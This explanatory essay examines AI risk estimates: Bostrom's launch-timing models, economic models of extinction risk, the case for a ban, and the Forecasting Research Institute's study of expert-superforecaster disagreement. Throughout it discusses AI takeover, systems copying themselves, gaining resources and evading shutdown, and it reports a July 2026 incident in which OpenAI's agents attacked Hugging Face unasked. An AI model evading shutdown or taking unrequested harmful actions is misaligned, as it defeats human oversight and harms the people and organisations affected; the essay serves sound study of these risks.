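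Bostrom could reply that a ban would also bind people who hadn't agreed to it, such as a dying woman who would take the gamble. His paper does discuss how much people's interests differ. By his formula, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best time to launch for someone with ten years left to live is when the risk falls to 48%. For someone with 60 years left, it's when the risk falls to 13%. He adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch. This only shows who might vote for a launch, and doesn't answer Häggström's point that somebody should ask them.

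Other readers objected to the models' assumption that everybody gets the longer life. Suppose only 1% of people get 1,400 years and everyone else still gets 40. With a 10% risk of extinction, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 48, so launching passes the test, even though it falls from 40 years to 36 for 99% of people.

Another reader noticed that Bostrom's p is the expected share of people who die. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader considers certainly killing 97% of people horrible, but thinks a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

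Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. He didn't mean it to show that a risk that high is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress isn't, even if the numbers are the same. He also noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance.

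The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. If the risk today is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%.

Bostrom's reply fairly describes the simple model, and his paper says plainly that its analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy. In the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that anyone looking for the best timing overall would need to include other important factors. But his abstract also says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which a hurried reader will probably remember. Häggström worries that policymakers and AI executives will remember it too.

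Rerunning the models each year wouldn't postpone the launch forever, though the same reader suspected it would. If the formula gives a three-year wait now, it will give two years next year, because the risk will have fallen by then. Bostrom does think real people might keep postponing, much as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water.

A stronger criticism is that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to get much longer lives without superintelligence. He grants that longer lives could change the timing a great deal. For instance, if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to survive until then. Someone who thinks such medicine is likely should want a much longer delay than the table gives, even with the same estimate of AI risk.

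### Trading wealth against extinction

In the 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones studied a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

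Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. People can turn it off at any time, which ends the risk and the extra growth but lets them keep what they've gained. Suppose also that people today would give up 6% of their consumption to avoid a 1% risk of extinction.

At first the AI is worth running, because it raises people's consumption by 10% and they would give up only 6% to avoid the risk. As they get richer, another 10% matters less to them, so they would give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid the same risk. They should turn the AI off when that share reaches 10%.

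How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists often write as γ (gamma). With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption makes life better by the same amount. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with γ = 3 it adds a quarter as much.

| Curvature (γ) | How long to run the AI | Total risk of extinction | Highest one-time risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
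|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 7.7% |

The last column replaces the yearly choice with a single gamble between unlimited wealth and death. With γ = 1, utility is unbounded, so enough wealth can make up for any risk short of certain death. With γ = 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good wealth can make a year of life. With these numbers, life today is already worth 6 out of a possible 7 at γ = 2, and 6 out of 6.5 at γ = 3. A one-time risk of 10% is therefore worth taking at γ = 2 but not at γ = 3. Two people who agree on everything about AI could still disagree about building it because one values extra wealth more than the other does.

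In Jones's paper, the total risk worth taking is much higher if AI also reduces deaths. In the example with γ = 3, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 7.7% to 54% if success doubled people's lifespans as well as giving them unlimited wealth. Doubling someone's lifespan roughly doubles the value of their life, whereas extra wealth adds less and less as they get richer. This difference is the main reason Bostrom's limits are so high.

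In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. They consider "transformative AI", meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such AI to take over the important decisions, partly because companies that kept slow humans in charge would lose to companies that didn't. If the AI is aligned, they call the result "cornucopia". The economy might then eventually grow almost as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. If the AI is misaligned, people may die immediately, or years later when it learns something new or gains a new ability.

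Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion would pay a lot to reduce even a small danger. If the danger couldn't be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. They find that only unbounded utility overturns this result, because the gains from AI-driven abundance can then outweigh the loss of everyone's future. Even then, the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety and alignment research, and note that their analysis leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

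Their conclusion depends on their assumptions about the takeover as well as on utility. They expect it to be irreversible, so they think people must get alignment right before it happens. Someone who thinks people could keep control of very capable AI, and fix its mistakes as they appear, would reject this part of the model before comparing p(doom)s.

Bostrom's model and the two economists' model both support spending on safety. If a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, every percentage point of extinction risk that researchers remove adds 14 years to the average person's life expectancy. Someone who accepted Bostrom's case for launching at a 10% risk of extinction would still have a very good reason to fund research that lowered the risk to 9%. Bostrom and the economists would disagree about what to do if the research failed to make the AI safe enough.

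### The same 10% under different assumptions

Counting future generations changes the timing more than any other factor so far. If we care mainly about whether humanity has a long future, the deaths of individuals while we wait matter much less than the chance that something other than AI wipes everyone out first. A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom's paper also summarizes, weighs this background risk against the risk of launching.

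If humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct from other causes each year, and a successful superintelligence would end this danger, it's best to wait until the risk from launching has fallen to h/(h + r), where h is the yearly background risk and r is again the speed of safety progress. If research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the wait is about 22 years, until the risk is just under 1%. This calculation gives no value to a future without people, even if AI systems build their own civilization, which some people would dispute.

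The table below applies each set of assumptions to a 10% risk. In the rows about timing, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Assumptions | Best choice at a 10% risk |
|---|---|
| Now or never; people now alive; 1,400 years if it succeeds | Launch (limit 97%) |
| The same, but each year counts 3% less than the last | Launch (limit 44%) |
| The same as the first row, but only 60 years if it succeeds | Launch (limit 33%) |
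| Free choice of date; people now alive; 1,400 years | Launch now |
| The same, but only 60 years if it succeeds | Wait about 4 years |
| The same with 1,400 years, but the actual death rate of 0.8% | Wait about 4 years |
| The same with 1,400 years, but research removes half the risk each year | Wait 1.6 years |
| Free choice of date; all future generations | Wait about 22 years |
| One gamble for unlimited wealth, γ = 2 | Build (limit 14%) |
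| One gamble for unlimited wealth, γ = 3 | Don't build (limit 7.7%) |

Discounting the future greatly lowers the highest risk people would accept, but that limit is still well above 10%. In the now-or-never model, people would refuse to launch at a 10% risk only if they discounted the future by more than about 22% a year, and few people discount their own survival that steeply.

The length of life gained doesn't change the now-or-never choice at 10% either, as long as superintelligence adds at least a few years, but it does affect the timing. If people would gain only 20 extra years, missing out is a smaller loss, so they have more reason to wait for a safer launch.

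In every version that allows a delay, it matters whether the delay would reduce the risk. If research removed none of the risk, waiting would only add deaths and background danger, and even someone who cared about all future generations would gain nothing from it. Their only choices would be to launch superintelligence now or give it up for good. So two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% but disagree about a pause should first ask each other what they expect researchers to do with the time.

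Bounded utility is the only assumption in the table that makes a 10% risk a reason never to build, and it does so only in a row where superintelligence brings only wealth. Anyone who uses that row to argue with Bostrom has to explain why AI that could make everyone limitlessly rich couldn't also cure cancer. Someone taking the view of Growiec and Prettner's planner could answer that humanity will continue through its children even if nobody lives longer, so extinction would be a far greater loss than the 40 years that each living person would lose.

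### The case for a ban

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, argue for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. Governments would impose the ban through a treaty with no end date.

Their case relies on the claim that people will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail, as they did with aircraft and bridges, but once a superintelligence has taken control, nobody can switch it off and try again. Growiec and Prettner cite the book for this point and give further reasons to expect the first attempt to fail. A highly intelligent system can have any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Training may also produce goals that its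 makers didn't intend. If all this is right, there is no safe way to proceed with anything like today's knowledge, and a company that stops alone only leaves the fatal step to someone else. That's why the book argues that every country should stop.

Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, only later. That's true of everyone now alive, but Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that there would be no later generations.

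Yudkowsky estimates the risk at above 95%. In Bostrom's simplest model, even a 95% risk wouldn't justify a permanent ban if we counted only people now alive, because launching would give them 70 more years of life on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever launched. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to want a permanent ban. Bostrom notes that they appear to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help make it safe.

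So we can treat the proposal as a long delay. Suppose the ban lasts 50 years, everyone obeys it, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. The next table shows how high the risk of launching today has to be for the ban to be the better choice.

| Effect of the ban on the AI risk | Risk needed if we count all future generations | Risk needed if we count only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
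| Removes nine-tenths of it | 5% | 71% |
| Removes half of it | 9% | 81% |
| Doesn't change it | no risk is high enough | 97% |

The last column uses Bostrom's figures, including his constant death rate, under which only 29% of people now alive would survive the 50 years. With a more realistic pattern of deaths, more of them would survive, so the first two figures in that column would be lower.

People who care about future generations could prefer this ban to an immediate launch even if they put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, far below Yudkowsky's estimate, as long as the ban removed at least half the risk. A shorter pause might be better than either, as the 22-year result suggests. People who count only those now alive would need a far higher estimate, and would also have to believe that the ban made the eventual launch safer.

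Yudkowsky and Soares could find this last part difficult. Someone who thinks the risk is 95% probably thinks alignment research is going badly. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, 50 years would bring 95% down to 57%, and launching would still be a terrible gamble. They need a reason to think the delay would achieve more than that, and their reason is that the exceptionally intelligent people would make faster progress. A skeptic who wants to challenge the ban could accept the 95% and ask whether that plan would work.

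The table also assumes that the ban itself does no harm. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might continue in secret, or in the countries least willing to cooperate. Governments might exempt their armed forces, moving AI research into military hands. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trained large models, making progress explosive once the ban ended. The apparatus for enforcing the ban could also push the world towards a global tyranny, a danger Dean Ball also raised in arguing against Max Tegmark. Bostrom thinks some of these risks would be smaller if the leading company used up its head start on safety work, or if the United States and China agreed to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check.

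If the 50-year ban carried a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, and we considered that tyranny as bad as extinction, the risk needed to justify the ban would rise. It would go from 5% to 16% in the first row, for someone who counts all future generations, and from 9% to 25% in the second. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should then oppose the ban, and someone who puts it at 30% should support it. Their difference over p(doom) would then be worth arguing about, but only after they had agreed on how dangerous the ban is.

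## Tracing the disagreement to its sources

Rosa puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 30%, and Tomas puts it at 1%. They have checked that the difference matters, because she supports a treaty that he opposes, and each would switch sides if they accepted the other's estimate. Now they want to know why their estimates differ.

They could argue all evening without making progress, because neither knows which beliefs the other's estimate depends on. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning, developed a procedure called double crux for finding those beliefs. Each person looks for a claim that would change their own mind, and then the two look for one that would change both their minds.

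Tomas begins by saying that AI won't overtake people this century. Rosa asks him to imagine learning that it will do so by 2040. He says he'd still put the chance of catastrophe at about 1%, because the developers could switch a dangerous system off. So his timeline isn't a crux, though he has argued about it for years. The off switch might be one, because he would go up to 15% if he learned that developers couldn't reliably shut down a very capable system.

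Rosa first mentions the race between companies, but if it ended tomorrow, her estimate would only drop to 25%. Then she considers Tomas's claim that developers could reliably shut down even very capable systems. If she learned that this was true, her estimate would drop to 5%. She doubts it and he is nearly sure of it, so they have found a double crux.

The claim is still too vague to check, so they might turn it into a question such as "By 2030, will independent testers find an AI system that can keep running when people try to shut it down?" Then they should ask again whether the answer would change their minds. If Tomas says that a chatbot dodging one shutdown command in a laboratory wouldn't change his mind, they need a harder test.

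Double crux works best when an estimate depends heavily on one or two beliefs. If Rosa's 30% came from a dozen beliefs, each worth a couple of points, changing her mind about one of them wouldn't change her estimate much. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people for eight weeks and found many small cruxes but no big one.

### The tournament and the follow-up study

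FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had left a puzzle. The median expert on AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a broader event than extinction, at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. FRI rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. They were closer on short-range questions. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. (Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score in July 2025, so both were too late.)

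FRI's research director says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people debating policy rarely state the probability they start from. FRI wanted to compare the beliefs of experts and accurate forecasters, while accepting that both groups might be wrong.

Some readers thought the tournament hadn't given the arguments a fair chance. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that they couldn't absorb it in a couple of months of discussion that also covered dozens of other questions. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

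FRI designed a follow-up study partly to test these explanations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to locate their disagreement. The study ran in April and May 2023 with 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

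The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics had extra reading about AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four.

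### What changed in eight weeks

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it's hard to say they became more worried as a group.

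Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other side's case closely matched what that side wrote. A deeper kind of understanding may take more than eight weeks, and a few participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But Alexander's explanation looks much weaker when skeptics have spent 80 hours on the subject and can state the other side's case.

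The strict definition doesn't explain the gap either. The staff also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. So the two groups disagree about far more than whether a few people would survive.

### How much an answer would tell one person

Waiting for an event that would change people's minds is a poor way to settle the argument if the event is very unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave those events only a 0.25% chance of happening.

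Value of information takes this into account. It measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own belief, weighted by how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose credence in catastrophe is 25%. She thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her credence will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her credence will rise to 29.7%. You can check that these average to 25%:

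0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

Her estimates with and without the event have to average to her current 25%, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If they averaged to 20%, she would expect to lower her estimate by five points once she had the answer, so she might as well lower it now. The event is probably good news that she doesn't expect, such as a breakthrough in alignment, so she would be only a little more worried if it didn't happen.

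The study measures these changes on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a move from 15% to 18%. In the example, her estimate of 25% means she is missing 0.81 bits of information about whether the catastrophe will happen. If the event occurs, she will be missing 0.34 bits. If it doesn't, she will be missing 0.88, slightly more than before, because 29.7% is closer to an even chance. Weighted by probability, the average is 0.77, so she expects to learn roughly 0.04 bits, or 5% of what an infallible oracle could tell her.

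That was roughly how informative the best available question was for the typical concerned participant. For the typical skeptic, the best question was worth nearly 10% as much as the oracle's answer, but skeptics had much less to learn because they were already almost sure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%.

### How much an answer would bring two people together

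Value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow or widen two people's disagreement. The highest-scoring question was whether METR (a testing organization then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosa and Tomas settled on a similar question.

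Rosenberg and colleagues show the calculation for a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. A no would bring them closer, and it's more likely. The study combines their forecasts of the event into a single 22% chance and finds that the answer should close about 5% of their disagreement, leaving a gap of about 21.5 points. (A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7, because the study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

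By Yael's figures, the gap wouldn't shrink on average. A 31.5% chance of a 30.3-point gap and a 68.5% chance of a 19.2-point gap average to 22.7 points, the same as the current gap. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than she does. So a good question for bringing two people's estimates closer is about an event that they'd interpret the same way but don't think equally likely.

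Other questions would increase disagreement. One asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their p(doom) by 2030. A concerned participant called Riley, who started at 30%, would drop to 15% if the answer was yes and rise to about 34% if it was no. A skeptic called Claire, who put the risk at one in a billion, would not change her estimate either way. Both thought a yes unlikely, so Riley would probably become a little more worried. By the study's estimate, this question would widen their disagreement by about 10%.

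### The cruxes for 2030

The table shows median forecasts for some of the most informative questions. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 25% when the study began, and the skeptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / skeptics) | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
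| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |

Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance. Such a solution would nearly remove the concerned group's fear but wouldn't change the median skeptic's view. The skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seeking power. For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people the group already trusted would change their minds.

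The concerned group's estimate of 25%, conditional on a METR finding, doesn't show that participants disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others thought it would be reassuring, because it would show that testers could catch such abilities in time.

Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person in each group wouldn't change their estimate if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year to 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them. Much faster growth did matter to the concerned group. Its median member saw a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% for the median skeptic. But of the 22 participants, ten would become more worried about catastrophe if such growth occurred, eight would become less worried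 because it would suggest that people could control powerful AI, and four wouldn't change their estimates.

### Closer over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the staff also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

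| When one of these first happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the total risk at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%, but the skeptics think most of the danger comes later.

This agreement shouldn't carry too much weight, since nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as the year 3023. It also doesn't mean that the groups should want the same policies now. If most of the danger comes after 2100, people have several generations to learn how to control AI, and a treaty this decade may do little good, but if it comes within twenty years, they may not get another chance to agree on one.

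Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Skeptics explained their later date by saying that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy what they had built. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

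A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study largely shared the concerned group's views, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. His answer to the study's main question could therefore make him look much more skeptical than he is.

### Disagreements that go beyond AI

Since no event before 2030 would close much of the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for broader differences in how the two groups think. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They reasoned that inventions take decades to spread, people are slow to give up old tools, and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so a sudden end this century would be extraordinary. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents.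 They thought it would be extraordinary for people to keep control of the world alongside something much smarter than themselves.

They also disagreed about how far to trust a long theoretical argument. Skeptics often said that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. If there are five of them and each has an even chance, the risk is about 3%. Concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for people to survive. With five of those at even odds, the risk is about 97%. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which list is correct. Both calculations also assume that the five steps are independent, but one failure may well make the next more likely.

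The argument about what AI would want shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches at home but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and asked why an AI would bother to do that to us. A concerned participant answered that an AI needn't hate people to kill them, because it could have other uses for the resources they live on. There was no superintelligence to observe, so they couldn't check who was right. The concerned group considered the reasoning strong enough to act on, while the skeptics wanted to see such behavior on a smaller scale first.

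The groups also disagreed about how society would respond. Skeptics thought that people would notice the danger, tighten the rules and shut down systems that misbehaved. Concerned participants thought that companies had strong incentives to be careless and that a capable AI might not give much warning. This looks like the easiest of the three differences to learn about, because we can watch how governments and companies respond. During the study, three concerned participants lowered their estimates when politicians started paying attention, although most of the group had said that particular AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much.

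One skeptic doubted that the disagreement mattered for policy at all. He said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high". These figures are close to the two groups' forecasts for that event. He may be right about cheap measures such as safety research, but the probability that would justify giving up superintelligence could easily lie between 1% and 25%.

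### How far to trust the study

FRI chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so their medians don't describe forecasters or experts in general. The selection may also have made persuasion look harder than it is. The skeptics had already taken part in one tournament about these risks and still gave low estimates. Anyone who had been persuaded by then wouldn't have been eligible.

Nobody knows whether people can accurately predict how a future event would change their minds. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question about AI killing large and growing numbers of people, its median estimate of the risk after such events was 37%. After about an hour's work on a similar version, it was 17%. The group had gone from treating these deaths as a sign of much higher risk to treating them as a sign of slightly lower risk, perhaps because they might frighten governments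 into acting. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that most of the questions' rankings could be due to chance.

The 5% figure is for one question. The staff didn't ask how people would respond if several events happened together, so a few surprising years could close more of the gap than the answer to any one question would.

The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle now refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration rather than its "potential and pitfalls", which suits a study in which the debate changed hardly anyone's mind.

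Other adversarial collaborations have done somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there was no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars in such projects can often run an experiment together, while FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and that spring's news.

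### Are skeptics just less familiar with the arguments?

A larger survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), seems at first to support Alexander's explanation. The opinions of its 111 respondents, who had experience in machine learning or AI safety, formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and people in the other saw future AI as an agent that might escape control.

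Respondents disagreed about the off switch, as Rosa and Tomas did. Of all respondents, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. About half of all respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who think of AI as a tool must agree with that too.

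The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and gain resources. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) Field concludes that explanations of AI safety should start with its basic concepts.

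That may be good advice, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts would make anyone more worried. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may come first. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship program in Cambridge. They presumably joined because they cared about the subject, so they would know the terms and fear the risk. The survey also can't show how common each view is among experts, because only 10% of the 1,090 people Field wrote to replied.

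FRI's skeptics read about AI risk for weeks, discussed instrumental convergence with people who believed in it, and still finished with a median estimate of 0.12%. Teaching the concepts might change the minds of people new to them, but it doesn't persuade everyone.

### Where the main crux stands in late 2026

For the METR question to resolve yes, METR or a project with similar aims has to conclude that the most advanced AI systems can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, can effectively acquire resources, and can evade deactivation "in the wild". As of early October 2026, no such group appears to have announced a finding that meets all three conditions, so the question is still open. It could resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no before the end of 2030.

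In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and did serious harm that nobody had asked them to do. This is relevant evidence because the skeptics had said that real demonstrations might persuade them, though theory wouldn't. Still, breaking into a company's computers is a different skill from surviving on computers elsewhere while people try to shut you down. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought that one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the rest for the largest models, because they run on specialized hardware. He wrote that meeting it would, by human standards, take a team of engineers.

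The attack may come closer to settling another of the study's questions, whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power. The study counts hacking that an AI does on its own initiative as power-seeking, so the attack seems to qualify. The answer then depends on what counts as disabling a system, since a developer might stop a group of agents but keep the model they run on. If the answer were yes, the median concerned participant said they would put the risk at 30%, and the median skeptic said 0.2%, a wider gap than the one they started with.

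The same thing could happen with the METR question long before it resolves. Suppose the attack makes Yael think a yes is 60% likely instead of 31.5%. By her own figures, her estimate of catastrophe should rise from 22.9% to about 26%. Suppose a skeptic with the group's median figures goes from a 1% chance of a yes to 20%. His estimate should rise from about 0.1% to 0.28%. Both would be more worried, and for the same reason, but the gap between them would grow in percentage points, even though the ratio of her estimate to his would fall from about 200 to about 90.

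These calculations assume that people would respond as they predicted in 2023, and the concerned group's response to politics shows that they might not. Skeptics may also decide that a yes doesn't count for much. One of them, James, said that an AI might have the three abilities "only barely", that the question doesn't require it to harm anybody, and that a yes would probably lead people to build better safeguards. These are reasonable points, and it helps that he made them before the result came in.

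Rosa and Tomas should do the same with their question about shutdown. Each can write down today the estimate they will give after a yes and after a no, and what sort of system would have to pass the test. If testers find such a system and Tomas stays at 1% instead of going up to 15%, they will at least know that the shutdown question wasn't his crux.

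## Weighing published estimates in policy

Rosa and Tomas can ask each other what they mean by p(doom), but most people see it as a percentage in a news story and have nobody to ask. Such stories became common in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% brought the term into general news. A minister could read the figure in the morning and have to answer questions about it in parliament that afternoon.

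### What readers were told

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), published by Axios the day after Hubinger gave his estimate, defines p(doom) as shorthand for a "best guess" at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner wrote that some people mean extinction while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The highest estimate on his list was 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The list also included Geoffrey Hinton, who had told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

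These were useful warnings, but the article also had a bar chart with 21.5% next to "dangerous AI capabilities". Under that headline, a reader could easily mistake this for the chance that AI kills everyone. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed), or comparable harm, between 2025 and 2030.

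The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%. The study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), passes on the researchers' warning not to add them up, because the categories overlap. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, but only 10% if they were all descriptions of the same disaster.

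Other writers changed the estimates themselves. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then paraphrased it as "by 2030", a period less than half as long. The Canadian newspaper L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon, who hadn't given a number. Even professional forecasters can be careless. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction, while Scribner reports it as a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome".

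Readers also got conflicting advice about whether to take the numbers seriously. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr carried in Greek, said the best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows, and the second-best is "probably not", though the odds are still worryingly high.

### Three ways to justify a probability

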